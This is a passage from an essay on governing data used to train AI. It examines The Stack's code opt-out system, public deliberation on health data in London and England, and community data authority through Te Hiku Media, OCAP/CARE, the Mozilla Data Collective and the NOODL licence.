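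Publishing a dataset with a removal form is much easier than sharing decisions about how to build it. Programmers can still look themselves up and opt out of v3, but it is less clear that the open collaboration has survived. The citation for v3 has five authors, compared with 66 for the second version, although that paper also covered training the models. Hugging Face thanks the BigCode community for work that "informed much of this pipeline".

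### Counting the requests

Few people opted out at first. *SantaCoder* (2023), a paper on BigCode's first model, reports that nine people had asked for their code to be removed by the end of October 2022. Of their 299 repositories, 138 were in the dataset and the other 161 had already been excluded because they lacked a permissive licence. By the time BigCode processed the data for its StarCoder model in early 2023, 44 people had opted out. For the second version of The Stack, it removed 1,561 repositories belonging to 91 users and organisations.

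Requests then seem to have risen sharply. People submit removal requests to BigCode as entries called issues on a public GitHub page, the "tracker". *GitHub / bigcode-project issue stats*, from Ecosyste.ms, a service that mirrors GitHub's records, lists 1,664 issues on this tracker. That total is probably out of date, since a commenter in *Opt-out form*, a Hugging Face discussion, had already counted more than 1,700 by November 2024.

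| Point in time | What was counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Removal requests | 9, covering 299 repositories |
| Early 2023 | People who had opted out | 44 |
| November 2023 | Users and organisations whose code BigCode removed | 91, with 1,561 repositories |
| By November 2024 | Requests on the tracker, by a commenter's count | Over 1,700 |
| Early 2026 | Issues on the tracker, as mirrored by Ecosyste.ms | 1,664 |

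It is uncertain how many of these requests BigCode acted on. The same commenter thought that even the earliest had gone unanswered. In an undated social media post, a programmer called scy said that 99.8% of the requests were still marked "open", some of them since March 2023. This would be damning if BigCode closed each issue after removing the code, but it could equally have left the issues open, and it did remove 91 owners' repositories for the second version. A reliable count would require comparing the repositories named in each request with the contents of later releases. Programmers can check for their own code, but they can't tell from the tracker how well the system works for everyone.

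### What a low removal rate means

The 1,664 requests amount to about 7 per million of the 224 million repositories in the full v3. This rate may understate the share of repositories whose owners objected, because one request can cover many repositories. The first nine requests covered about 33 each, and the removals for the second version averaged 17 per owner. If the requests on the tracker resembled these, they would cover roughly 28,000 to 55,000 repositories, which is still a tiny share, at about 130 to 250 per million.

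Even this correction is rough. Some people may have filed several requests, while others may have asked to have code removed that was not in the dataset. Most of the requests also predate v3, so they are objections to earlier, smaller versions.

A bigger problem is that people can object only if they know about the dataset. The share of owners who opt out is the share who know about it, times the share of those who object, times the share of objectors who send a request, and BigCode can observe only the result. Suppose that 40 million people and organisations own the repositories in v3, and that each of the 1,664 requests came from a different owner who knew about The Stack. If only 4,000 owners had heard of it, about 42% of them would have opted out, which would suggest widespread opposition. If 20 million had heard of it, the removal rate would be the same, but only about one in 12,000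 of those who knew would have opted out, which would suggest something close to general acceptance.

Between January and March 2023, BigCode members also held interviews and workshops with 50 people, mostly from North America and Europe, including software engineers, research scientists and community managers. Hughes and colleagues report that most felt neutral or positive about the use of their permissively licensed code, and that nobody they interviewed wanted to opt out. Participants liked the search tool and valued having the choice to opt out.

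These results are of some value as evidence because the participants knew about the dataset and could have objected. But BigCode found them through the Alan Turing Institute, The Turing Way and two events on open data and the internet, where people are likely to be unusually enthusiastic about sharing. The discussions also took place before The Stack included unlicensed code.

People who had opted out gave very different answers when BigCode asked them why. Recurring themes included a preference for opt-in and a feeling that using their code without paying them was unfair. Some worried about legal liability if a model's output could be traced back to them, or about personal information in their files. Others thought their code was too poor to learn from. This group is as unrepresentative as the workshop participants, since everyone in it had already decided to leave. A random sample of repository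 owners, each told about The Stack before being asked, would be far more informative than either group.

### Should people have to opt in?

In the *Opt-out form* discussion, a defender of The Stack called it a practical middle ground, big enough to train good models and more open and consensual than the usual practice of collecting code in secret. A critic replied that this was a false choice, because BigCode could have asked for permission first.

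The critic is right that secret collection was not the only alternative. It is harder to say whether opt-in would have worked. If BigCode had waited for owners to agree, it would have had to reach millions of people, many of whom no longer look at old projects, and most would probably never have replied. The dataset would have been much smaller and tilted towards programmers who follow AI closely. Companies that collect code without telling anyone would have continued to do so, with an even greater advantage over open projects.

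Those are good reasons to think that opt-in is burdensome, but they do not mean that people who stay silent have agreed. Another commenter in the same discussion noted that the Apache 2.0 licence, which many programmers use, explicitly permits copying but dates from 2004, when nobody choosing it could have had today's language models in mind. The commenter contrasted this with medical research, where participants learn about the likely consequences before they agree, and suggested new licences that would let programmers state their wishes about training.

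European law also distinguishes opt-out from consent. In a 2019 case about website cookies, the EU's Court of Justice held that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent. A project that includes people's personal data by default therefore needs another legal basis, such as legitimate interests, which GitHub relies on. Opt-out may still be a useful safeguard, but it is better described as a right to object than as consent.

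The right to opt out is weaker the more work it takes to use. Opting out of BigCode takes two clicks, but a programmer who wants to avoid AI training altogether must also find and contact every other AI developer. *Good Luck Opting Out*, a report from the American privacy organisation EPIC, makes the same complaint about consumer data, where people must send separate requests to a long list of companies. BigCode's opt-out tracker is also public and shows each objector's GitHub username, which may put some people off.

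A compromise would be to let owners state their wishes once, in a file that AI developers check before collecting anything. Websites already have such a file, robots.txt. Laurent Le Meur, who directs the European Digital Reading Lab and works on a similar signal for publishers, reports that his talks with GitHub did not produce a way to add such a signal to repositories (Le Meur, 2026). He also says that AI developers are not following new opt-out signals. In September 2025, Common Crawl published a list of the legal opt-out requests it had received from publishers, because many people who used its archive did not know about them (Common Crawl, 2025). Such a list spares publishers from writing to every developer, but only if developers consult it.

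### When the code belongs to a group

Large open-source projects do not fit individual opt-out, which assumes that each piece of code has one owner who can decide about it. NixOS, a Linux-based operating system, depends on volunteers who contribute to shared repositories held by an organisation account. In July 2026 one of them started a forum thread, *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, after finding that the dataset included the organisation's repositories. The volunteer did not want their own contributions used for training but could not opt out on the organisation's behalf, and asked someone with higher privileges to do it.

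Others disagreed. One argued that anybody who contributes under the MIT licence has already agreed to unrestricted use, and that people with strong views should raise them when a project chooses its licence. The volunteer answered that they had accepted the licence's terms, including its requirement to keep the copyright notice, but did not believe that the dataset or the models trained on it met that requirement. Another contributor was happy to have their work used, because models trained on more Nix code would be better at helping NixOS users. That contributor proposed putting the question on the agenda of the project's Steering Committee.

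No setting in BigCode's tool could have satisfied everyone. Removing the repositories would override the people who wanted better models, and leaving them in would override the volunteer who objected. Removing only that volunteer's lines would also be difficult, since other people edit and build on them. NixOS needed a fair way to decide as a group, but BigCode's system accepts the decision of whoever controls the account, whether or not that person asked anyone else.

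Open working groups do not solve this either. A NixOS volunteer with a research background could have joined BigCode and argued for a different removal rule, but joining would not have given them the right to speak for NixOS.

### Copies and trained models

Even a sole owner whose request succeeds may not get all of their code out of the dataset. BigCode's opt-out applies to individual repositories, and permissive licences allow anyone to copy a project into a new one. *StarCoder* (2023), the paper on BigCode's main model, acknowledges that such copies are hard to eliminate. Deleting a project from GitHub did not guarantee its exclusion either. *Am I in The Stack?* says the dataset's second version may contain repositories that are no longer on GitHub, because Software Heritage had archived them.

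Duplicate files make the result of an opt-out request hard to predict. To build the training version of v3, Hugging Face groups near-identical files and keeps one from each group, preferring the file whose repository the most users have marked as a favourite. If it removes an opted-out repository before this step, it may keep someone else's copy of the same file. If it removes the repository afterwards, the file disappears only if the kept copy came from that repository. Hugging Face says that it applies opt-outs before release, but doesn't specify whether it does so before or after removing duplicates.

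Hugging Face could probably extend a removal to exact copies, since the full version of v3 records every repository that contains an identical file. But a permissive licence entitles other people to keep and share those copies, and some of them may want their repositories in the dataset. Someone would have to decide whose wishes prevail, and BigCode's rule of asking the repository's owner does not resolve the conflict when the same code has several owners.

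Old versions of the dataset are another obstacle. By May 2023, users had downloaded The Stack 50,200 times. They had agreed to keep their copies up to date, but BigCode has no obvious way to check whether they do. In *Legal issue(s)*, a developer who uses the name arborelia complained that the search tool showed their code as removed from version 2.1 while Hugging Face was still distributing version 2.0.1. If so, users who had promised to use the newest version could still download an older one from the official source.

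Removing code from the dataset also does not affect models already trained on it. BigCode trained StarCoder2 on version 2.0.1, so a programmer whose code was not removed until version 2.1 had opted out too late to keep it out of that model.

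## The case for deliberation by a cross-section of the public

Even an opt-out that removed every copy of someone's work would not stop a model from learning about them through other people. If a patient keeps their posts out of a company's dataset of forum threads about illness, the model can still learn from other members' posts how people with that illness tend to write. An insurer might then use the model to guess who has the illness, including people who opted out. Opting out can also affect people who agreed to take part, because if members of one ethnic group opt out more often than others, the model will probably serve the whole group worse. Supporters of public deliberation conclude that individual consent cannot settle which uses of data are acceptable, because each choice affects people who did not make it.

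Someone therefore has to decide for everyone, and supporters argue that the best guide is the judgement of a representative group that has had time to learn about the issue and discuss it. An opinion poll reaches more people but often asks about things they have never considered. In a nationally representative survey of 2,068 people for NHS England's *Cohort 4 report*, only 28% knew that anyone was linking health data with other records, such as those held by other government departments. Campaigners know far more but are self-selected. People who don't object could accept a project or simply not know about it, as with the low removal rate for The Stack. Online voting, as in the Polis software or the Collective Constitutional AI experiment, can include more people but gives them less chance to question experts and one another.

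Legislatures also decide for everyone, so this argument supports mini-publics mainly on questions that the law leaves open. The argument also assumes that participants form their own informed judgement, which depends heavily on how the organisers run the event.

### How a mini-public works, and how to steer one

The fullest example comes from health data. OneLondon, a partnership of the NHS and local government in London, wanted to link Londoners' health and care records. In February and March 2020 it brought together about 100 residents for a four-day Citizens' Summit. The polling company Ipsos MORI and the King's Fund, a health think tank, designed and ran the summit. The main account is OneLondon's *Public deliberation in the use of health and care data* (2020).

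The commissioner first frames the question, and this may be the easiest point to steer the result, since participants are unlikely to choose an option that nobody mentions. OneLondon asked which trade-offs Londoners would accept within existing technical and professional constraints, which left less room to ask whether to join up the records at all. The usual safeguard is an oversight group that can challenge the question and the plan. The Summit's group had 11 members, including Phil Booth of medConfidential, which campaigns for medical privacy, but three came from OneLondon itself. OneLondon says the group led to significant changes in the method and content.

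Organisers usually choose participants by stratified random selection. They might write to 20,000 randomly chosen addresses, sort the volunteers by characteristics such as age, ethnicity and education, and draw lots within each category until the panel resembles the population. A commissioner can influence the outcome by deciding which characteristics to balance, though publishing the targets and having an outside body run the draw make this harder. Neither step accounts for the people who ignore the letter, so if 800 people volunteer, the panel is drawn only from the 4% who were willing to take part.

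The Summit's recruiters approached people on the street rather than using a lottery. They filled quotas, including 25 people from each of four age bands, at least 40 from Black, Asian and minority ethnic backgrounds, and 20 from each of five areas of London. They also recruited at least 30 people who were unconcerned about data, 30 who decided case by case, and 30 who were unwilling to share personal information whatever the benefits. The last quota was a useful safeguard because a panel can match the census and still contain few sceptics. Participants had to speak English and received £400 for attending both weekends.

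The organisers then brief the participants, and a commissioner can tilt the briefing by picking sympathetic speakers or by describing the benefits more vividly than the risks. Before the Summit, clinicians, analysts, industry staff and patient representatives helped decide which dilemmas to present. The organisers told experts to give facts, not opinions, which may favour the commissioner because the case against a data project often rests on a judgement about whom to trust. The programme in OneLondon's *Citizens' Summit* lists OneLondon's own programme director as a speaker on all four days and no speakers from a privacy campaign, though some members of the oversight group attended and answered questions. OneLondon published the slides, handouts and videos, so critics can check the balance.

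Participants spend much of their time discussing what they have heard. At the Summit they sat at tables of about ten, each with a facilitator. Facilitators can sway a discussion by choosing whom to call on and which points to write down. All the Summit's facilitators followed the same guide, and the organisers reshuffled the tables daily so that people met different views. England's later national programme also required an independent evaluator to attend.

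On the last day, four working groups each wrote a recommendation with about eight conditions, presented it to all the participants, and revised it after a vote and written comments. Only 38% of participants fully supported the first draft on oversight. The group that wrote it then set a minimum age for citizen advisers, explained how to recruit citizen representatives, and removed a reference to public surveys.

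Whoever words the final ballot has considerable influence. Participants voted on whether London's health and care organisations should pool de-personalised data for "proactive care, planning and research and development", and 98% agreed. But a person who accepted planning and opposed commercial research could not record that view. A separate vote on each use would have been more informative, as would letting participants write the ballot and giving them a right to publish a dissenting statement.

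Finally, the commissioner responds to the recommendations, and it can accept only those that match what it already planned. This would be easier to spot if it had promised to answer every recommendation in writing by a fixed date, with reasons for each rejection. OneLondon made a looser promise. A panel of health leaders and politicians responded on the last afternoon, and Health Innovation Network's *Londoners set out their expectations for appropriate use* (2020) reports that local leaders undertook to use the public's expectations "to shape policy for London".

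### Did participants change their minds?

Reports on mini-publics often fail to distinguish three results: participants changed their minds, they made recommendations, and policy changed. Any one of these can happen without the others, and the evidence for each is different.

Responses to the Summit's questionnaire suggest that participants' views changed considerably. The share who found it acceptable for a company to use de-identified health data for research rose from 27% to 81%, and the share who felt able to influence decisions about health data rose from 21% to 80%. But participants had to "think back" to what they had believed beforehand, so the starting figures rely on memory. People who have just spent four days on a subject may well exaggerate how much their views have changed.

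A change of mind is also weak evidence of good judgement, because a skilful sales presentation could produce one. The conditions that participants attached to their support are better evidence.

### What Londoners asked for

The Summit's participants wanted the NHS to charge for access to data, with fees that rose with an organisation's turnover and potential profit, and to receive a share of the benefits, such as royalties or cheaper drugs. They ruled out access for insurance companies. They also asked for an annual report in plain English on who had used the data and why.

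For oversight, the Summit's participants recommended a citizens' advisory group, two or three citizens on decision-making boards, and a powerful elected representative for London to hold the system to account. They wanted experts to lead on detailed decisions. Those who drafted this recommendation wanted a voice but not necessarily the final say, because they thought others were better qualified to judge. This complicates using the Summit as evidence for binding public control.

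OneLondon then tested the recommendations on about 20 people from groups that often struggle to get healthcare, including refugees, homeless people and former prisoners. They broadly agreed, but migrants and refugees objected to a condition the Summit had approved about maintaining "British values". They also wanted citizens on decision-making boards to be paid, whereas the Summit's working group had favoured covering only expenses. OneLondon acknowledged that one day gave them too little time to absorb the material.

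Later deliberations dealt with narrower questions. In 2022, OneLondon asked Londoners how far to replace local approaches to data with a London-wide one. In 2023, it formed a Citizens' Advisory Group of 102 people, who spent three days on research access and charging, according to *Public recommendations on using health data for research published* (2024). OneLondon's *What do Londoners think?* reports five deliberations with 301 participants. The participants' combined conditions include independent access committees of clinicians, researchers, patients, lay members, and legal and data protection experts. They also require each project to have a clear public benefit, an agreed purpose and a time limit, and they rule out direct access for the police.

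These deliberations were mostly about health records in general, so applying them to AI takes some care. A time limit on access works well when a researcher only consults records, but less well when the researcher uses them to train a model, because the model keeps what it learned after access ends. An access committee would also have to decide whether the model may leave the secure system, who may use it and for how long.

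### What London adopted

London now has several of the bodies that participants asked for. Project teams that want data from across the city can apply to the Independent Information Access Group, a third of whose members are citizens. This group makes a recommendation to the Data Access Committee for each area of London, and the committee decides. These committees include patient representatives as well as health and care organisations, according to OneLondon's *Public Involvement Update 2025/26*. OneLondon has also published a register of projects approved since December 2025.

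The Summit probably contributed to this. Deborah Millington, a participant who became a citizen representative on the programme, said that leaders had acted on the recommendations. In OneLondon's *Involving Londoners in our work*, Millington describes advising on how to set up the access group. This account is more specific than most claims about a mini-public's influence, though it comes from someone inside the programme. Other changes might have happened without the Summit. National health policy requires secure data environments, where researchers analyse records without taking them away, so London would have needed one anyway.

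Some of the recommendations are unfinished or are not mentioned in a later update. Participants wanted people to be able to opt out of having their data used for planning and to opt back in later. In slides updated in August 2026, OneLondon (2026) was still considering how to run opt-outs across the region. Its 2025/26 update does not mention an elected representative.

The access group does affect particular projects. In September 2025 it declined to recommend a prostate cancer project until the applicants improved it, according to OneLondon's *Independent Information Access Group (IIAG) Minutes* (2026). Members could not see how Londoners would benefit and wanted assurance that the purpose was not solely commercial. They asked the team to justify keeping the data for 12 months or reduce the period to six, and noted that patients had no continuing role in delivering the project. Three of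 the seven members present were citizens, including the chair. The minutes do not record who raised each objection, so it is unclear whether a committee of professionals would have raised the same ones.

### The advisory group and OncoLlama

The Citizens' Advisory Group has had a smaller role in AI. Zhang, Jin and colleagues built OncoLlama by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 8B language model to extract details such as diagnosis, stage and treatment from clinical text (*OncoLlama*). Much of this information exists only in letters and reports, and one London hospital trust alone has 400 million documents, according to OneLondon's *OncoLlama* (2025). The project is checking the tool's results and using them to study inequalities in cancer care across several regions. Its partners include Amazon Web Services and Meta.

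In January 2026, OneLondon held a webinar on OncoLlama with 24 public representatives from London, Cambridge, Leeds, and Kent and Medway. They gave their views on the project and the use of clinical notes, and advised on language that might build trust. OneLondon then shared the findings with the Citizens' Advisory Group in a regular update (OneLondon, 2026). In terms of Arnstein's ladder, OneLondon consulted the representatives and informed the advisory group. Its updates record no deliberation or vote by the full group on OncoLlama. Because the tool already existed, the webinar could influence how the project used and explained it, but not the decision to build it.

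The published records also don't clearly show what the access group approved. OneLondon reports that it launched OncoLlama and three other projects in November 2025 with the group's approval. But the minutes for January 2026 list a review of the London projects as future business and note "pressure for these projects to be approved". The earlier approval may have been for the call for projects, which the group discussed in July 2025, rather than for access to data. Minutes of the November meeting might settle the matter, but the published collection omits them. OneLondon's *Large Language Models ('OncoLlama') for Pan-Cancer Data Enrichment*, OncoLlama's entry in the public register, dates the project's ethical approval to July 2026, eight months after the launch.

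Before the launch, the full advisory group could have deliberated on whether to train models on clinical notes and on what terms technology companies might take part. It had already spent three days on similar questions about research, so its members would have had some relevant background.

### England's national deliberations

OneLondon's method became the model for a larger programme. In early 2024, NHS England and the Department of Health and Social Care commissioned the research agency Thinks Insight & Strategy to run public deliberations on health data. They initially set aside up to £2 million for public engagement. NHS England's *National public engagement on the use of health and care data* describes how the programme combines deliberation with a survey and separate sessions for people whom a large event would not suit. The programme has had four rounds, or "cohorts", each with a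 new group of roughly 120 people.

| Cohort | Dates | Question | Main views or recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May to July 2024 | How should researchers and companies get access to data? | Safe access under fair rules, with fees to support the NHS |
| 2 | November 2024 to January 2025 | How should a single patient record work, and who may use GP data? | Strong security, with experts and the public involved in decisions about use |
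| 3 | February to April 2025 | What choices should people have about opting out? | A choice about who uses data, though some came to see sharing within the NHS as part of using it |
| 4 | November 2025 to February 2026 | When may the state link health data with other data? | A clear public benefit, an opt-out, and independent approval of every link |

Cohort 2 began with 120 people and ended its 15 hours of deliberation with 98, according to HTN's *National engagement on public trust in data use for single patient record* (2025). Cohort 4 kept 115 of its 133 participants over five sessions. Its organisers recruited partly by lottery and partly by choosing people with particular characteristics. They also spoke with 71 people, in interviews or small groups, from communities that earlier research had often missed. DARE UK's *NHS England Engagement Series* describes the resulting support for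 linking data as conditional.

Cohort 4 produced 22 recommendations. Participants wanted a national body, independent of government and with public members, to approve or reject every request to link data. It could overrule government departments and would publish both the requests it approved and those it rejected. Participants could not agree on whether the state should ever use linked health data for enforcement, such as finding people who claim support they are not entitled to, or controlling immigration. NHS England published this disagreement, which is a good sign, since it could have left it out to make the result look tidier.

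The researchers combined the participants' ideas into draft recommendations and asked the participants to check them about two months later. Participants could correct the wording, but most of the drafting happened between meetings. An observer would have to compare the original notes with the final list to know how much the researchers changed.

The government's documented response is much less substantial than the recommendations. NHS England's *National engagement on data* (2025), the report on cohort 1, appeared in March 2025, about eight months after the workshops ended. NHS England's *Cohort 2* (2025) carries a notice that the recommendations are "not official government policy". By July 2026 the department's policy teams were considering cohort 3's recommendations. NHS England also says that the recommendations are "supporting future change", but its overview of the programme, updated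 in August 2026, identifies no policy that changed as a result. The lack of a response to cohort 4 means little so far, because its last workshop was only in January 2026, but it is harder to excuse for cohort 1, which finished deliberating in 2024.

None of the four cohorts deliberated mainly about training AI models. Their views on public benefit and independent approval could reasonably apply to a company that wants patient records for training, but they did not consider, for instance, whether the company could sell the trained model after its access to the records ended.

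### Can a hundred people speak for millions?

Critics object that these groups are very small. If the Summit's 100 participants had been a random sample, its 87% vote for a single set of data policies across London would have had a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way, which is precise enough for most decisions. But the participants were not a random sample, and people who discuss a question for four days do not vote independently of one another. The quotas also gave roughly equal numbers of places to people with each of three attitudes to data, regardless of how common each attitude was in London. The percentages therefore cannot be read as estimates of opinion across London. OneLondon accepts that the Summit was not an opinion poll.

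Small groups can also miss whole communities. A community that makes up 1% of the population has about a 37% chance of having nobody in a random group of 100. Defenders reply that a mini-public is meant to find reasons and conditions, which does not require a large sample, and that organisers can hold separate sessions for people it is likely to miss. The dispute over "British values" supports both sides. A hundred Londoners had approved wording that some refugees found excluding, and a separate session with only about 20 people revealed the problem.

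A further problem is that learning makes participants less like the public they represent. If the Summit's recalled figures are roughly right, about a quarter of participants accepted company research before the event and 81% did afterwards. Londoners who did not attend presumably still think much as the participants did at the start, so a policy based on the 81% could surprise most of the city. Supporters can fairly answer that juries also learn things the public does not know, and that nobody would prefer a verdict from people who had not heard the evidence. But deliberation is then a guide to what people might accept on reflection, not to how they will react to news of a project. OneLondon recognised this when it said that it would have to explain the Summit's reasoning to other Londoners and test whether they agreed.

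### Who controls the process, and who has to answer

The organisation that commissions a mini-public usually pays for it, sets its question and has an interest in the answer. NHS England's stated aim was to build and maintain trust in the use of data, which is not quite the same as finding out whether that trust is deserved. Participants can still recommend more than a commissioner might like, as cohort 4 did when it proposed a body with power over government departments. But they are much less able to reject a project if the commissioner asks only how to carry it out.

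An AI company would need stronger safeguards than the NHS, because it could profit directly from a favourable recommendation. If it convened a mini-public on the forum posts, it could give forum members and privacy campaigners some of the speaking time, put "do not use the posts" on the ballot, and let an independent oversight group set the question. A company that refused these safeguards would give people good reason to doubt the result.

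The most damaging objection to public deliberation is that the organisations that commission it seldom have to act on the participants' recommendations, or even respond to them. Making the recommendations binding would solve this, but the organisation would still be liable for the result. A duty to respond is easier to defend. The organisation would publish its response to each recommendation before it began training, and some participants would return a year later to check what it had done. It could still reject their advice, but it would have to give its reasons while it could still change the dataset.

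## The case for giving communities authority over their data

A duty to respond would make a mini-public's advice harder to ignore, but the advice would still come from the general public. Māori, the Indigenous people of New Zealand, make up about 17% of its population (Kukutai, *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, 2024). A panel of 100 that mirrored the country would have about 17 Māori members, and the other 83 could outvote them on whether a company may train a model on recordings of Māori elders. Supporters of community authority think the other 83 should not have a vote. They hold that some data belongs to a group, and that the group should decide what happens to it rather than just give advice.

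Individual consent does not protect members of a group who gave no data but are affected by how it is used. Starting in 1990, members of the Havasupai tribe in Arizona gave blood to university researchers for what they understood to be a study of diabetes. Researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia and ancient migration, and the migration work contradicted the tribe's account of its origins. That affected every Havasupai, including those who had never given blood. In 2010 the university paid $700,000 to 41 members and returned the samples.

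The argument is stronger for some groups than others. A tribe has members, leaders and customs for settling disputes. The people on a patient forum share an illness and perhaps little else, so it is less clear that they could own data together.

### OCAP and CARE

First Nations in Canada set out an early and influential version of the case for community authority over data in 1998, while running their own health survey. Their principles, known as OCAP, are ownership, control, access and possession. Ownership means that a community collectively owns information about itself, much as a person owns their personal information. Control means that it may direct every stage of research that affects it. Access means that it can obtain data about itself wherever that data is held, and possession means that it physically holds the data.

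The argument for OCAP came from First Nations' experience with outside researchers, who had studied them for decades, chosen the questions themselves, and published findings that the communities could neither check nor use. Possession is the most practical of the four principles because a community that runs the server holding its data can refuse a request itself. If the data is on a university's server, the community depends on the university to honour its ownership.

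In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published the CARE principles: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. It wrote them in response to the FAIR principles, which say that research data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A well-documented archive of Māori speech that any company could download would satisfy FAIR, but its speakers might gain nothing from it and have no say in its use. CARE adds that the community should benefit from the data and govern it, that users should be able to show how their work supports the community, and that the community's rights and wellbeing should come first at every stage.

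A university can try to follow CARE while keeping the data, whereas following OCAP means handing the data over. This makes CARE easier to adopt, but also easier to adopt half-heartedly. A company could fund a few scholarships, call them collective benefit, and still make all the decisions.

### Te Hiku Media

Te Hiku Media is a charity in Kaitaia, in the far north of New Zealand. It began in 1990 as a Māori-language radio station and belongs to five tribes. Presenters interviewed elders on air, and staff recorded important community meetings, first on audio tape and later on video. In May 2013, elders and other native speakers passed two resolutions that started the station's move to digital media, according to Te Hiku Media's *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022). The station opened an online archive in 2014, partly because 84% of the tribes' members live outside the region.

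Transcribing thousands of hours of audio by hand was slow, so in 2018 Te Hiku set out to train computers to transcribe te reo Māori, the Māori language. It needed recordings paired with exact text, so it asked the public to read phrases aloud. Karen Hao reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2022 that about 2,500 people had recorded some 310 hours in ten days. Te Hiku attributes its success in gathering speech partly to the trust it had built as a tribal broadcaster.

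Te Hiku answers to the five tribes and calls itself the guardian of the recordings, not their owner. It does not release Māori data openly, and its staff handle requests according to tikanga, or Māori customs. Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* explains that its small team cannot respond to everyone and puts requests from Indigenous communities first.

One of several versions of the guardianship licence, Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, covers the service that lets other people's software use its language tools. Applicants get access if their intentions fit Māori customs and values and they sign a binding agreement. According to Kukutai, they may not engage in surveillance, tracking, building collections of Māori text or speech, mining Māori data, or anything else inconsistent with Māori data sovereignty. Someone who sends in recordings for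 transcription remains their guardian and decides whether Te Hiku may use them to improve the service. An approved school could therefore transcribe interviews with local elders, but a company could not use the transcripts to train a rival Māori model.

These terms give Te Hiku wide discretion. An outsider may struggle to predict which intentions fit tikanga, and applicants would probably learn more from a record of past decisions than from the licence.

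The main source on accuracy is *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024), a paper by Te Hiku's own team. The word error rate fell from 27% to 10% as the training data grew from about 400 to 5,000 hours and the team changed the model's design. This rate is the number of words the system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* (Lee), an article from the chipmaker NVIDIA, gives an accuracy of 92%, which would mean an error rate of about 8% if Te Hiku measured both the same way.

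Te Hiku's system is harder to compare with general models. Cleary (2024), in *Future-proofing te reo with data science*, repeats *Time* magazine's judgement that the system outperforms similar attempts by major technology companies, but gives no figures for those companies. Te Hiku also built its own test set, so its score cannot be compared with one that a company obtained on other recordings. The claim is plausible, since few organisations are likely to have as much carefully checked Māori speech. But general models have improved a great deal since 2024, and a fair test would run several current systems on recordings that none of them had trained on.

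Community authority more clearly affected one decision about whether to release a model. Many speakers in the Far North pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakarongo* ("listen") sounds like *hakarongo* but keeps its spelling. A new version of Te Hiku's model handled changes of speaker better and had a lower error rate, but it had begun to write some of these words as gibberish. The language specialists would not accept it, so the team held it back. The engineers suspected that 930 hours of added English had strengthened the model's link between the sound and the letter "h". They added about 90 hours of regionally varied Māori speech and over 500 hours of synthetic speech that switched between languages. This fixed the problem, and the error rate fell further. A company could also hire language specialists, but it might not let them delay a model that scored better on average.

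Te Hiku's most ambitious project, Papa Reo, aims to let smaller Indigenous communities build their own language tools. It won government funding in 2019. Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* describes it as a seven-year programme, so the original funding should run out around 2026. The replacement funding will matter a lot, because Te Hiku cannot sell the recordings freely to pay for the work.

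The licence has spread a little and is a government lab's default for Māori cultural content (Digital.govt.nz, *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*). But in 2024 New Zealand had no Māori data sovereignty law, and its Privacy Act did not recognise collective rights (Kukutai, 2024). In October 2025 the tribal leaders' data body published an AI framework and urged government agencies to adopt it (RNZ, *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data*, 2025). *Māori-Led AI* (Tukaki, 2026) reports a new partnership in August 2026 to base AI on tikanga. That November the Māori technologist Amber Craig was still warning against giving data to companies that "don't care about us" (Hill, *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*, 2026).

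### Trusts, cooperatives, licences and platforms

Te Hiku had an archive, staff and tribal backing before it trained any models. A group without these, such as the patient forum, would have to choose a legal form for holding its data.

In a data trust, a trustee controls the data and has a legal duty to act in the members' interests, so it could turn down a generous offer for the data if it thought the deal would harm the members. In a data cooperative, members pool their data and govern it democratically, usually by electing a board. A community licence needs no new organisation, because whoever holds the rights in the data writes the terms and attaches them to the dataset. A hosting platform stores the dataset and lets the contributor set conditions for each download.

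| Form | Who decides | What an unhappy member can do |
|---|---|---|
| Data trust | The trustee | Challenge the trustee for breach of duty |
| Data cooperative | The members, or a board they elect | Vote, stand for the board or leave |
| Community licence | The rights holder, when writing the terms | Press for different terms in the next release |
| Hosting platform | The uploader, within the platform's rules | Complain to the uploader or the platform |

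Trusts and cooperatives give members more ongoing control than licences do, but they need money, legal advice and people willing to run them. *Terms of Care* presents licences as more practical for small organisations that lack these.

Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, has moved towards letting contributors set the terms for their data. Volunteers for its Common Voice project read sentences aloud to create speech data, which Mozilla released under CC0, a tool that waives copyright so anyone can use the recordings for any purpose. More than a million people contributed over 30,000 hours in 300 languages, according to Axios' *Mozilla establishes AI data-sharing collective* (2025). They could decide whether to record but not how their recordings were used, and some communities asked for other licences.

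In November 2025 Mozilla formally launched the Mozilla Data Collective, where uploaders choose the licence, the price and who may download. It is now the only official source of Common Voice datasets, so developers who want them need an account and must accept its terms. By May 2026 it had become a separate British company, with more than 190 organisations sharing over 600 datasets, according to the Mozilla Foundation (2026). Uploaders can now require their approval for each download. Dataset sales began on 30 July, according to Pangeanic, one of the sellers. The uploader keeps the whole licence fee, and the buyer pays the platform a further 5%.

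All these controls belong to the uploader. The people whose voices are in a dataset benefit only if the uploader consults them, so the platform has the same weakness as BigCode's rule that whoever controls a GitHub account decides about its code.

The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL) sets terms that depend on the user's country. Its designers, the legal scholars Chijioke Okorie and Melissa Omino, argue that identical terms for everyone favour companies that already have computing power and capital. Users in Africa and other developing countries may use a NOODL dataset if they credit the source and share adaptations on the same terms. Users in countries that the World Bank classes as high-income must also provide a benefit that the dataset's provider chooses, such as money, computing power, training or a role in building the system.

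Tarkowski (2026), in *NOODL*, calls the licence an experiment. In April 2026 it covered one dataset, of speech in Dholuo, a Kenyan language with about 5 million speakers. People who had helped to create the dataset chose the licence in workshops, but its text does not require a provider to consult the community about what benefit to ask for. It also exempted companies in China, because China did not count as high-income. Lelapa AI, an African research lab, has written a variant called Esethu that would close that gap by distinguishing between Africa and everywhere else.

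### Three licences for photographs

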